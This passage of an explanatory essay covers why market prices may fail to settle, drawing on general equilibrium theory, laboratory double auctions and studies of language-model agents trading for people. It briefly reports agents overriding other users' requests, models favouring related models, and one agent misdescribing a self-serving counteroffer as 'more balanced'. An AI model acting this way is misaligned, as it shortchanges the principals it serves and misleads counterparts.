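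Scarf reported that prices settle if all agents have the same objective and would respond to a doubling of wealth by buying twice as much of everything, however unequally they own the goods. Different objectives remove that guarantee, but prices can still settle, as they do for A and B if the steps are small.

### Why consistent agents are not enough

Scarf's agents make no mistakes. Each has a clear objective and buys the best bundle it can afford. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that rational choice by individuals guarantees very little about how a whole market behaves. If every agent chooses consistently, total excess demand must be continuous, obey Walras's law, and stay the same when all prices double. For nearly any pattern of excess demand that meets these conditions, one can invent a group of consistent, self-interested agents whose choices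 add up to it, at least while no price is close to zero. The group needs no more agents than there are goods.

The trouble comes from adding up the agents' demands. A price change makes some agents richer and others poorer, and those who gain may want different things from those who lose. So designers cannot make prices settle simply by giving each AI agent a more coherent objective. They would also need to know something about how the agents' tastes and possessions fit together. The theorem does not show that strange patterns are likely, since they may arise only when agents have very particular tastes and possessions.

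Better rules of adjustment exist that could work in every market. They resemble Newton's method for solving equations, which uses the slope of a curve to calculate the size of each step, so nobody has to choose it. In the compute market at a price of 1, excess demand is −1 and its slope is −6, so Newton's method lowers the price by 1/6, to 0.833. The next two rounds give 0.856 and 0.857.

With many goods, such a rule requires the slope of every good's excess demand with respect to every price. For 1,000 goods, that is up to a million slopes. Simon and Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, proved that no rule that always converges can use substantially less information. Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, showed that any rule that adjusts prices in steps, using only a finite amount of information about excess demand, fails to find an equilibrium in some market, even with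 just two goods.

These results are a problem for Hayek's account of prices, which was appealing because a manufacturer could respond to the price of tin without knowing what had happened to the mine. Under tatonnement, whoever sets the price of tin needs to watch only the market for tin. A rule that made prices settle in every economy would also require knowing how the demand for tin responds to the price of bread, and so on for every pair of goods, which is much closer to what a central planner would need to know. A market can run on local knowledge, but its prices are then not guaranteed to settle.

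### Trading before prices settle

Real traders buy and sell before prices reach equilibrium, and these trades change who owns what. Suppose the first price in the compute market is 1, which is too high. A wants to sell 7 units of compute but B wants only 6, so they swap 6 units of compute for 6 of data. The price then moves to the equilibrium for their new holdings, and they trade again. The table compares this case with one where the first price is too low and one where it is already at equilibrium.

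| First price | First trade | Final price | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7 compute for 5.25 data | 0.90 | 2.64 compute, 5.57 data | 7.36 compute, 4.43 data |
| 0.86 | 7 compute for 6 data | 0.86 | 3 compute, 6 data | 7 compute, 4 data |
| 1.00 | 6 compute for 6 data | 0.81 | 3.43 compute, 6.46 data | 6.57 compute, 3.54 data |

A high first price for compute leads to a low final price. A sells most of its compute while it is expensive and becomes richer, and because A spends most of its wealth on data, demand for compute falls. All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, but A gets more of both goods in the last row than in the first. The final price therefore depends on the prices of early trades as well as on the agents' objectives and endowments.

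Trading before prices settle makes the outcome harder to predict, but prices are at least as likely to settle. Where economists had proved that tatonnement converges, prices generally still converge if agents trade at current prices, because a swap of equal value leaves each agent's wealth unchanged at the moment of trade. In the early 1960s, economists also found two processes that converge even when goods are not gross substitutes.

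In the Edgeworth process, which Hirofumi Uzawa named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, agents trade at current prices whenever some of them can gain and none would lose, each judging by its own standard. Since the gains cannot continue without limit, trade eventually comes to rest. This assumes that agents can find and arrange every such trade, which may be difficult. In Scarf's economy, no two agents can make a swap from which both gain, because agent 2 has no use for agent 1's compute and agent 1 has no use for agent 3's storage. All three gain if each passes half a unit to the agent that wants it, but somebody has to notice this and arrange it. As Fisher recounts, David Schmeidler showed that a beneficial trade never needs more participants than there are goods, but with thousands of goods it could still need thousands of participants.

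Frank Hahn and Takashi Negishi's process, published in 1962, requires less coordination. It assumes that willing buyers and sellers find each other quickly, so a good may have frustrated buyers or frustrated sellers, but not both. The price then moves against those who are frustrated. In the last row of the table, A still wants to sell one more unit of compute after the first trade, and the price of compute falls. A had hoped to end with 3 compute and 7 data but has to accept 3.43 and 6.46, which it ranks lower. These disappointments lower the total of what agents expect to achieve, until their plans become compatible.

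This resembles Hayek's picture of people revising plans that have failed, but traders in the Hahn process are far less intelligent than Hayek's. They expect every purchase to go through at current prices, however often they are wrong. An agent may also find someone selling what it wants but have nothing the seller will accept. Kenneth Arrow and Hahn later dealt with this by having everyone pay in money, but then had to assume that nobody ever runs out.

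### No favourable surprises

Fisher's *Stability, Disequilibrium Awareness, and the Perception of New Opportunities* (1981) models traders who know that the market is out of equilibrium and try to profit from it. They expect prices to change and take into account that they may be unable to complete a trade. Fisher proved that such a market can remain unstable only if traders keep perceiving new opportunities that they had not foreseen. Otherwise they use up the old ones and the market converges. Where it ends up depends on its history, and if traders still face limits on what they can buy or sell, the end point may not even be an equilibrium in Walras's sense.

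In his 1983 book, Fisher called the condition No Favorable Surprise. It rules out unexpectedly good prices, but also new products, new uses for old ones, changes in tastes, better ways to run a firm, and even opportunities that an agent only imagines. The proof holds for a wide class of markets, but Fisher (1983) acknowledged in *Dynamics and stability*, a chapter of the book, that because the proof is so general, it shows little about how any of them works.

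David Glasner (2022), in *Franklin Fisher on the Disequilibrium Foundations of Economics*, thinks the assumption hides two deeper problems. The first is that some mistakes go uncorrected. An agent that fails to sell compute today learns at once that its price was too high, but if it is wrong about next year's price and next year's compute is not yet traded, nothing corrects the mistake. The second is that a correction to the price of compute may upset a market for storage that had been in balance, so the adjustment itself can create the surprises that Fisher had to exclude.

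Glasner suggests that Fisher's result may fit a weaker claim by the economist Axel Leijonhufvud, that an economy has a "corridor" of stability. Within the corridor, firms and households absorb disappointments by drawing on inventories, cash and credit. After a large shock or a long series of bad ones, these reserves run out and people cut their spending, which lowers other people's incomes and leads them to cut spending too. If this is right, stability depends on the size of traders' reserves as well as the rule by which prices move. AI agents with tiny balances and no inventories would have a narrow corridor.

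### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Even a market that converges may take too long to be useful. Computer scientists measure this by how the number of steps grows with the number of agents and goods. In 2009, Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in a class of markets where agents have quite simple objectives. The benefit an agent gets from each good rises in straight segments that grow flatter as the agent gets more of it, and the agent's total benefit is the sum across goods. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may be hard. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, no rule that a computer could carry out will bring prices to equilibrium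 quickly in every market of this kind.

Prices settle much more easily in some other markets. Many of the results showing fast convergence concern Fisher markets, in which buyers have fixed budgets and sellers only want to sell their goods. According to *Balancing the Robustness and Convergence of Tatonnement* (2019), Richard Cole and Lisa Fleischer were the first to prove, in 2008, that a fully decentralised version of tatonnement converges quickly in some of these markets. The goods have to be substitutes, but each price can change on its own schedule.

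In another method, proportional response, each buyer adjusts its spending by dividing its budget among the goods in proportion to the benefit it got from each in the last round. The price of a good is then the total spent on it divided by the amount for sale. A buyer with $10 that got 6 units of benefit from compute and 4 from data would next spend $6 on compute and $4 on data. Researchers first studied this rule to explain how computers share files in peer-to-peer networks. When each extra unit of a good is worth as much to a buyer as the last, the proven bound on the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For other substitutes, the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round, which is much faster.

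In 2025, Goktas and colleagues found a way around Scarf's counterexample. Each round of their method, mirror extratatonnement, has two parts. It first makes an ordinary adjustment to get a set of trial prices and computes excess demand at those prices. It then returns to the original prices and adjusts them by that excess demand. In Scarf's economy, when prices are scaled so that their squares sum to 6, the product of the prices at equilibrium is 2.83. Starting from prices of 2, 1 and 1, whose product is 2, an ordinary step of size 1 lowers the product to 1.92 after rescaling, which is further from equilibrium. With the same step size, the simplest form of the two-part step raises it to 2.08, which is closer to equilibrium.

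Goktas and colleagues describe the method as the first step-by-step rule known to converge in Scarf's economy while adjusting each price using only that good's own past prices and excess demands. It also converged in all their simulated markets, which had up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods. The earlier impossibility results still stand. The proof requires that excess demand not change too abruptly along the path prices take, which is hard to check before running the method, and the main experiments began with a search for a suitable step size. The agents also have to report what they would buy at trial prices without trading. This would be tedious for people but easy for software, though the method relies on the agents answering honestly.

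In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (2005) argues that Walras's auctioneer is implausible because the calculation it requires is too hard. He proposes instead that small, temporary groups of agents trade whenever they can gain. The number of trades they need grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the square of the number of goods, which is manageable even for very large markets.

Axtell's process always comes to rest at a Pareto efficient allocation, but different agents pay different prices for the same good along the way, so his result is more about trade coming to rest than about a single stable price. Trade also changes the distribution of wealth, and the outcome depends on who happens to meet whom. Some groups may end up worse off than if they had traded only among themselves. Ghosal and Porter object that the result also assumes a great deal of information within each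 bargaining group, since the members have to find a deal that benefits them all. This is easier for a small group than the auctioneer's task, but strangers who hide their limits from each other may still fail.

### The Austrian reply

An Austrian economist might answer that whether prices settle is the wrong test. Mises denied that markets ever reach their final state, and Kirzner claimed only that alert traders push them toward it. Fisher's theorem even suggests that a market could converge for a bad reason, because nobody in it was discovering anything new. On this view, a market needs to correct errors faster than new ones accumulate, but it does not have to reach equilibrium. Kurt Schuler argued similarly, in a comment on Glasner's essay, that we should compare markets with realistic alternatives such as central planning, not with an imaginary equilibrium. Glasner agreed that markets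 do better than central planning.

The reply is partly right, since A and B would lose very little if the price of compute wandered between 0.84 and 0.88 forever. But Scarf's example also counts against even a tendency toward equilibrium. Every price in it responds correctly to its own market, yet prices as a whole get no closer to equilibrium, so correcting each error locally need not reduce the total error. In an earlier post, from his blog's *Archive for the 'general equilibrium' Category*, Glasner accepts that economies have stabilizing tendencies but says that economists have "almost no formal theory" of how they work.

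Kirzner's alert trader could supply what is missing, depending on what the market lets the trader do. Suppose a trader notices that the price of compute is alternating between 0.60 and 1.50. If it can only send orders to the program that sets the price, it will order a unit at 0.60 in the hope of selling at 1.50. This raises excess demand from 3 to 4, and with a step size of 0.3 the next price is 1.80 instead of 1.50, so the swing widens. If the trader can name its own prices, it can offer sellers 0.80 when the program's price is 0.60, and offer buyers compute at 0.90 when the program's price is 1.50. The trader profits, and both the sellers and the buyers get a better price than the program's.

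## How have prices behaved in markets of people and simple programs?

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Most financial and commodity exchanges now work roughly this way. No auctioneer adjusts the prices, so the theory of tatonnement does not establish how they will move, and economists have run experiments to find out.

### Students with secret limits

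Smith (1962) reported ten such markets in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. Most used undergraduates, and they typically had 20 to 40 traders. In the first, 11 buyers and 11 sellers each held a card with a private price limit. The limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and the equilibrium price was $2.00. Traders raised their hands and called out bids and asks, and each pair that agreed on a price dropped out. When deals stopped, Smith reopened the market for another "day" with the same cards.

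Every trade over five days took place between $1.70 and $2.25, though the cards alone did not force the price to $2.00. The buyer with a limit of $3.25 could have traded with the seller who wanted $3.25, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on, until everyone had traded without gaining anything. The typical distance of trade prices from equilibrium, which Smith measured as a percentage of the equilibrium price, fell from 11.8 percent (about 24 cents) on the first day to 3.5 percent (about 7 cents) on the fifth.

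Prices moved strongly toward equilibrium in eight of the ten markets, sometimes starting far from it. In one market, sellers would have taken $4 or less, but the equilibrium price was $10.75. The average price there rose from $5.29 on the first day to $10.90 on the fourth.

The two failures had different causes. In one market, every seller had the same limit, $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. Trades settled about 20 cents higher because sellers were reluctant to trade for no profit. Smith later repeated the design with cash payments, including a few cents for completing any trade, and by the third day every trade was at $3.10. In the other market, only sellers could name prices. Some buyers overpaid on the first day and then refused high offers, and prices stayed below equilibrium. Prices moved back toward equilibrium as soon as Smith let buyers bid as well.

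The second failure suggests that the trading rule matters, though Smith ran that test only once. An earlier classroom market also supports this: in 1948, Edward Chamberlin let students walk around and haggle in pairs, and prices were volatile. Smith made every quote public, but he also repeated the market to let traders learn, so the contrast does not show which change helped more. Keeping traders' limits secret does not seem to be essential. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices still converged when traders knew everyone's values and costs, but not when some traders had market power.

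### Traders that bid at random

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced people with programs that had no strategy. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Gode and Sunder ran five double auctions, each with 12 traders, and compared business students with two kinds of "zero-intelligence" program. The first kind picked any whole number from 1 to 200 at random as its bid or ask. The second also picked at random, but never a price at which it would lose money. Neither kind remembered or learned anything.

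Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains as a share of the largest gains possible. The students and the programs with limits both came close to 99 percent, while the programs without limits did worse. Sunder (2022) explains in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that such programs are meant to reveal the properties of the market itself, not to match human intelligence.

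The bicycle market shows why random traders can do so well. Each sale adds the buyer's limit minus the seller's limit to the total gain. The price cancels out because the seller receives what the buyer pays. If Ada and Ben buy from Xi and Yves, the total is (100 + 80) − (30 + 60), or $90, the maximum.

Suppose the six traders quote at random but never at a loss, and continue until no two of them could both gain. Only three results are possible:

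| Who buys | Who sells | Total gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | Xi and Yves | $90 | 100% |
| Ada and Cy | Xi and Yves | $80 | 89% |
| Ada, Ben and Cy | Xi, Yves and Zoe | $70 | 78% |

Four things keep efficiency high:

1. The limit rules out harmful trades. Cy can never buy from Zoe, because he would pay at most $70 and she wants at least $90.
2. Traders keep getting new chances, so two people who could both gain rarely miss each other for good.
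3. Eager traders tend to trade first. To buy from Yves, a bid must be at least $60. If bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the buyer's limit, Ada's is high enough 40 percent of the time, Ben's 25 percent and Cy's 14 percent.
4. When the wrong person does trade, little is lost. If Cy buys the bicycle that Ben should have bought, the total falls by only $10, because their limits are close.

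Without limits, trade would continue until all three bicycles were sold, and the total would always be $70. If Zoe wanted at least $200 for hers, the total would be minus $40. With limits, the total could not fall below $60, because Zoe would not sell hers.

The second step depends on a rule that Gode and Sunder described as a simplification. After each trade, their market cancelled all outstanding quotes, so traders had to draw new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91 percent with the rule but 50 percent without it, because traders whose first quote was poor could not try again without the rule. They also found that a market can do well without cancelling every quote, as long as enough traders get to try again.

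Gode and Sunder called the rule against trading at a loss a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could enforce it. If Ben has $200 and bids $150 for a bicycle that is worth only $80 to him, the market has no basis for rejecting the bid. Only his own judgement can stop him from making it. They conclude that random traders do well partly because they are already rational in one respect, since they never trade at a loss. This objection seems right. A principal can give an AI agent a hard spending limit, but the limit protects the principal only if it reflects what the purchase is worth.

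### Efficient trade at the wrong price

A market can be highly efficient even when its prices have not settled. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of trade prices within a day was 8.53 for random traders with limits and 1.70 for people. Random traders' prices tend to narrow during the day, as the buyers with the highest limits and the sellers with the lowest finish and leave, but prices scatter again the next day because the programs do not learn.

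Gode and Sunder meant a weaker kind of convergence, in which prices end the day near equilibrium. But Cliff and Bruten showed in their 1997 reply, *Zero is Not Enough*, that even the average price among random traders can differ significantly from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric, and that probability theory predicts the size of the gap.

Suppose ten sellers each want at least $60 for a bicycle and five buyers would each pay up to $100. The equilibrium price is $60, because at any higher price all ten sellers would want to sell but there are only five buyers. Suppose also that the market draws one random bid and one random ask at a time, within those limits. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, both lie between $60 and $100, and the bicycle sells at whichever quote came first. The average price is $80. With ten buyers and five sellers, the equilibrium price would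 be $100, but the average would still be $80. If quotes stay open and the best one wins, the average moves toward equilibrium but never reaches it.

All five possible sales take place in either case, so efficiency is 100 percent even though the price does not indicate whether bicycles or buyers are scarce. Hayek's manufacturers would learn little from such a price. In a symmetric market, errors above and below equilibrium cancel out, which can make it look as if random traders had discovered the right price.

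The students whom Smith paid faced a similar market, in which every seller had a minimum price of $3.10, and they reached the equilibrium price in three days. Random sellers could not have done so, because they do not lower their asks when a rival undercuts them. With a little learning, however, programs can trade much as people do. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a program that uses past quotes to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then chooses the one with the highest expected profit. Its prices had a median standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as people's. Agents that care about profit also have a reason to learn. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman let a learning program search for better strategies in a market of zero-intelligence traders, and it found some that earned more.

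### People in Scarf's economy

All these markets had a single good. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, by Anderson, Plott, Shimomura and Granat, tested Scarf's three-good economy in the laboratory, using a double auction in which traders could name any price. Average prices still circled, as the theory predicts, and they converged in versions of the economy where it predicts convergence.

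In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay repeated the circling version in six sessions with 15 people each. In each session, five people started with 10 units of good A, five with 20 units of good B and five with 400 units of cash. Each person needed two of the three in fixed proportions, and the experimenters paid them according to what they held at the end of each four-minute period. The equilibrium prices were 40 for A and 20 for B. In the last seven periods, average prices never came close to both figures in any session. In 79 of 85 comparisons between periods, prices moved around the equilibrium in the direction that tatonnement predicts.

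Traders captured 77 percent of the possible gains, but even wildly wrong prices would have given 67 percent in this economy. Traders captured only 31 percent of the gains above that level. The people who started with good A received about half of the gains, and those who started with good B received about a fifth.

Goeree and Lindsay then changed the trading rule in six new sessions with the same numbers of people and the same goods. Each trader filled in a schedule showing how much they would buy at each of a range of prices, and a computer found the prices at which supply and demand balanced. Average prices were 40.6 and 22.2, efficiency rose to 95 percent, and the three groups earned roughly equal amounts. So changing the trading rule can remove the instability. But the computer received each trader's demand at many prices, whereas a double auction reveals one quote at a time, and traders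 could submit only schedules of a form that guarantees a single set of balancing prices in Scarf's economy.

Prices also circled even though traders in these double auctions paid in cash, so money alone does not make prices settle. But this money was unusual because it was worth nothing to the traders who started with it unless they also had matching units of good A. In Smith's markets, a dollar of profit was worth a dollar whatever the price, and the limit on a buyer's card did not change. In Scarf's economy, a change in the price of A changes how much its owners can spend on B. The experiments do not separate the benefit of trading only one good from the benefit of using money with a steady value.

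### Agents that copy or learn

In 2007, the economist Herbert Gintis simulated economies with several goods and no common price. Each agent used its own private list of prices to decide which swaps to accept. From time to time, agents that had done badly copied the prices of agents that had done better, occasionally with small changes. The private prices gradually became similar and ended up near equilibrium.

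Gintis's result is consistent with the laboratory results because he changed how prices form. A rise in a public price makes every owner of that good richer at once, which drives Scarf's cycle. In Gintis's model, an agent that raises its private price too far loses sales, and others stop copying it. Seagren (2010) points out in *Examining Social Processes with Agent-Based Models* that each run of such a simulation works out the consequences of one set of assumptions. Gintis therefore showed that imitation can bring prices close to equilibrium, but not that people or AI agents would imitate in this way.

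In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Michael Johanson and colleagues placed agents in a simulated landscape where they could gather, swap and eat fruit. The agents differed in what they liked and what they were good at gathering. They started with no trading strategy and learned by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that brought more reward. They learned to barter, and exchange ratios moved in the directions expected from supply and demand. When a fruit was plentiful in one region and scarce in another, exchange ratios differed between the regions, and some agents learned to carry the fruit from where it traded for less to where it traded for more, much as Kirzner's entrepreneurs would.

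These agents predate today's language-model traders, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that programs can discover trade for themselves, but whether they did depended on the rewards and on how the designers let them make offers. Moving in the right direction is also a weaker result than reaching equilibrium.

In these experiments, the trading rule and a refusal to trade at a loss accounted for most of the efficiency of simple markets. Accurate prices also required either traders that adjusted to each other or a computer that had their demands in advance. Even people who adjusted well did not reach accurate prices in a double auction when the goods were linked as Scarf described. Smith's results are therefore a good guide for agents that buy one good with a fixed limit, but a poor one for agents whose budgets and needs shift with several prices at once.

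## What happens when language-model agents trade?

Smith gave each of his students a price limit, and Gode and Sunder gave one to each of their programs. A language-model agent that trades for a person usually has to work out the limit from what the person tells it, and then it bargains in words.

### A marketplace of Claudes

Sixty-nine employees of the AI company Anthropic let its language model, Claude, trade their belongings for them in December 2025 (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person then got an agent with those instructions and $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners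 met afterwards to hand over the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, only one of which counted. In two versions, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The same items were on offer each time, so Anthropic could compare the prices different models negotiated for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12.

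In Project Deal, a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and buyer both times. Mises's theory allows for this difference when two traders have no close rivals, and most of the goods in Project Deal were one of a kind. Its prices are therefore weak evidence on whether AI agents would find a common price for identical bicycles.

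The people with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers trading small things with colleagues, so they may not have looked hard for a bad deal. But Kirzner's account of how markets correct themselves depends on somebody noticing the error, and a person who can't tell that an agent overpaid has no reason to replace it.

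### When agents know each other's limits

Anthropic could not calculate how much the participants might have gained, because nobody knows exactly what a second-hand snowboard is worth to each of 69 people. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting what the goods were worth to each agent. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly with copies of one model trading with each other, and told every copy to maximise its own gain. They varied how much each agent knew about the others.

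In one game, two agents swap goods. Suppose A has 2 units of compute and B has 2 units of data. A values a unit of compute at 2 and a unit of data at 4, while B values a unit of compute at 5 and a unit of data at 1.

| Exchange | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 compute for 1 data | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 compute for 2 data | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 compute for 2 data | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If A knows only that B prefers compute to data, an obvious proposal is to swap everything evenly, which produces the largest total gain. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would give up both units of data for one unit of compute. That trade is better for A but loses a quarter of the possible gain. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 behaved this way in a market that Erdogan and colleagues describe. They traded one for one when they knew nothing about each other's values, two for two when they knew the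 rankings, and one for two when they knew the exact figures.

Across 90 such markets, giving agents exact figures instead of only rankings lowered the gains of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum. Despite the example above, it raised Sonnet 5's gains from 72 to 86 percent, because Sonnet 5's agents often missed good swaps when they knew only the rankings. Exact figures became more useful as the number of goods grew. With ten goods, nine of the ten models did better with exact figures than with rankings, and the tenth did about equally well with either.

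Agents can also learn about each other by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues lengthened the conversation from two messages to twelve, gains rose by 31 percentage points for GPT-5.1 agents that started with no information about each other, but by only 3 points for agents that already had the exact figures.

In a second game, a buyer and a seller bargain over one item, and the total gain is the same at any price they agree on. With only two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers who opened got 69 percent of the gain when both sides knew only that a deal was possible, and 97 percent when both knew the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Sellers who responded got 27 percent and 0.4 percent. Suppose Ada would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and Xi would sell it for as little as $30. If they divided their gain in these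 proportions without knowing each other's limits, the price would be about $78 if Xi opened and $49 if Ada did. If they knew the limits, it would be about $98 or $30. Most of the models divided the gain more evenly with six messages than with two, though Grok 4.7 sellers who opened still took 99 percent.

### Why disclosure broke the auction

The largest losses came in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. The six agents each submitted one price at the same time. A computer paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest bid with the second lowest ask, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

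The table gives the gains of five models as a percentage of the maximum. In the first column, the agents knew the ranking of the buyers and of the sellers. In the second, they also knew everyone's exact limit.

| Model | Rankings known | Exact limits known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

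The bicycle traders can show what went wrong. Suppose all six limits are public. Xi would sell for $30 but knows Ada would pay $100, so he asks $70. Ada knows Xi would take $30, so she bids $60. Yves asks $75 and Ben bids $55, for similar reasons, while Zoe asks more and Cy bids less. The computer pairs Ada with Xi and Ben with Yves, the two sales that would produce the maximum gain of $90. But Ada's bid is $10 below Xi's ask, so the computer stops at the first pair and nobody sells anything.

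Erdogan and colleagues found this pattern in the bids. When exact limits were known, sellers on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models bid further below what the item was worth to them. The computer still paired the right agents. If every profitable pair had traded, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would each have achieved more than 99 percent of the maximum. The halfway price encourages such bids because each dollar Ada takes off her bid saves her 50 cents, as long as the sale goes through. The damage was worst in markets where even the least profitable of the efficient trades had a wide margin, which gave both sides more to bargain over.

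This result comes from a single round, so an agent that asked too much could not lower its price or come back for another "day". People in repeated double auctions could do both, and their prices converged even when everyone's limits were public. Agents like Opus 5.5 might recover most of the lost gains if they could try again, but a business that runs one-shot auctions among AI agents has good reason to keep the agents' limits private. It is less clear whether the business should also hide the rankings, since the 94.6 percent comes from agents who knew them.

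### Do the agents want different things?

All the agents in Project Deal ran on Claude, and most of those in Erdogan and colleagues' markets faced copies of themselves. In the auctions, agents pressed so hard for their own side, even against their own copies, that both sides lost. In one conversation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share of the gain from 27 to 93 percent. The other GPT-5.1 agent objected, and they settled on a more equal split. The problem remained when Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and every combination did 5 to 15 percentage points worse in auctions where exact limits were known.

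So instructions can give copies of one model opposed objectives. It is harder to tell how much each agent reflects its principal's character. Some Project Deal participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others asked for hard bargaining. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, on its price once Anthropic controlled for the owner's asking price, or on what buyers paid. But the agents were not simply ignoring their instructions. One employee told his agent to speak like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

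Asking prices did affect sale prices. Aggressive sellers had asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and their items sold for about $6 more. In Mises's terms, the agents brought their owners' rankings of goods against money to the market. The owners' wishes about negotiating style had little effect on the terms of the deals. Exchange can still take place, because it only needs traders to rank goods differently, whatever their temperaments.

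*Agentic Interactions* reports the opposite finding about instructions. People created agents to act for them, and the researchers matched the agents with many counterparts. Results depended heavily on who had created the agent. The creators' gender and personality helped to explain how their agents fared, even though the agents did not know these things. People also differed in "machine fluency", the researchers' term for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims. The two studies may disagree partly because people gave instructions in different ways. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and turned the answers into a prompt, which probably evened out differences in skill.

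An agent may also have leanings that nobody asked for, because training does not fix an objective precisely. Hadfield and Koh compare training to an incomplete contract, since a designer cannot specify the right reward for every situation, and conclude that we cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in seven settings where one model could help or harm another, for instance by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others.

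If the same leaning appeared in a negotiation, a seller's agent might give away some of its principal's money because the buyer's agent was a related model. This would matter in a one-to-one bargain like those in Project Deal, but hardly at all in a large market where everyone takes the price as given. Cassel and colleagues caution, however, that the behaviour they measured looks like concern for others but may have another cause. The auctions suggest that a firm instruction to maximise one's own gain can outweigh any favouritism towards related models.

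Agents that each serve a different user may fail to coordinate. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), simulated users shared things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. Where the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped.

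Those agents shared the resource, whereas Hayek's argument requires each agent to own a part that it can trade. The result still shows that a single planner can do well when the group is small enough for one agent to hear what everyone wants. Erdogan and colleagues found something similar when they gave exact values to a mediator that proposed the swap with the largest total gain. The mediator came close to the maximum, even in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rankings. Hayek's case against planners concerned larger societies, in which no one could collect the information.

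### Does trade between AI agents discover anything?

A sceptic might accept that AI agents can trade but deny that their prices carry new information. The price of tin is informative because somebody on the spot knew that a mine had failed. A language model's estimate of a used bicycle's value comes from text that people wrote about earlier sales. The sceptic would argue that when two such agents haggle, their price only repeats what human buyers and sellers had already discovered, and that if people stopped trading, the agents would have nothing to base their prices on.

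This is a fair worry about agents that guess at values, though it applies less to Project Deal, where the owners supplied the limits. But it suggests that trouble may arise when people convey what they know and want to their agents, which they must do before prices can reflect it. Hayek asked how a planner could ever gather knowledge scattered among millions of people. Each agent faces a small version of the same problem in learning from its principal.

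Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) lets us test both views. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and swapped the books on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the agent would have ordered each pair the same way. On average, the agents agreed with their principals on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but random guessing would get 50 percent.

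Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When the company reran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

The sceptic's claim is too strong for this case. Before the chats, nobody knew which employee in which office would want which book, and no model could have learned it from old text. Each agent had a little of that knowledge, and the swaps put it to use. The second view fits better, since the main loss arose between the person and the agent, before trading began.

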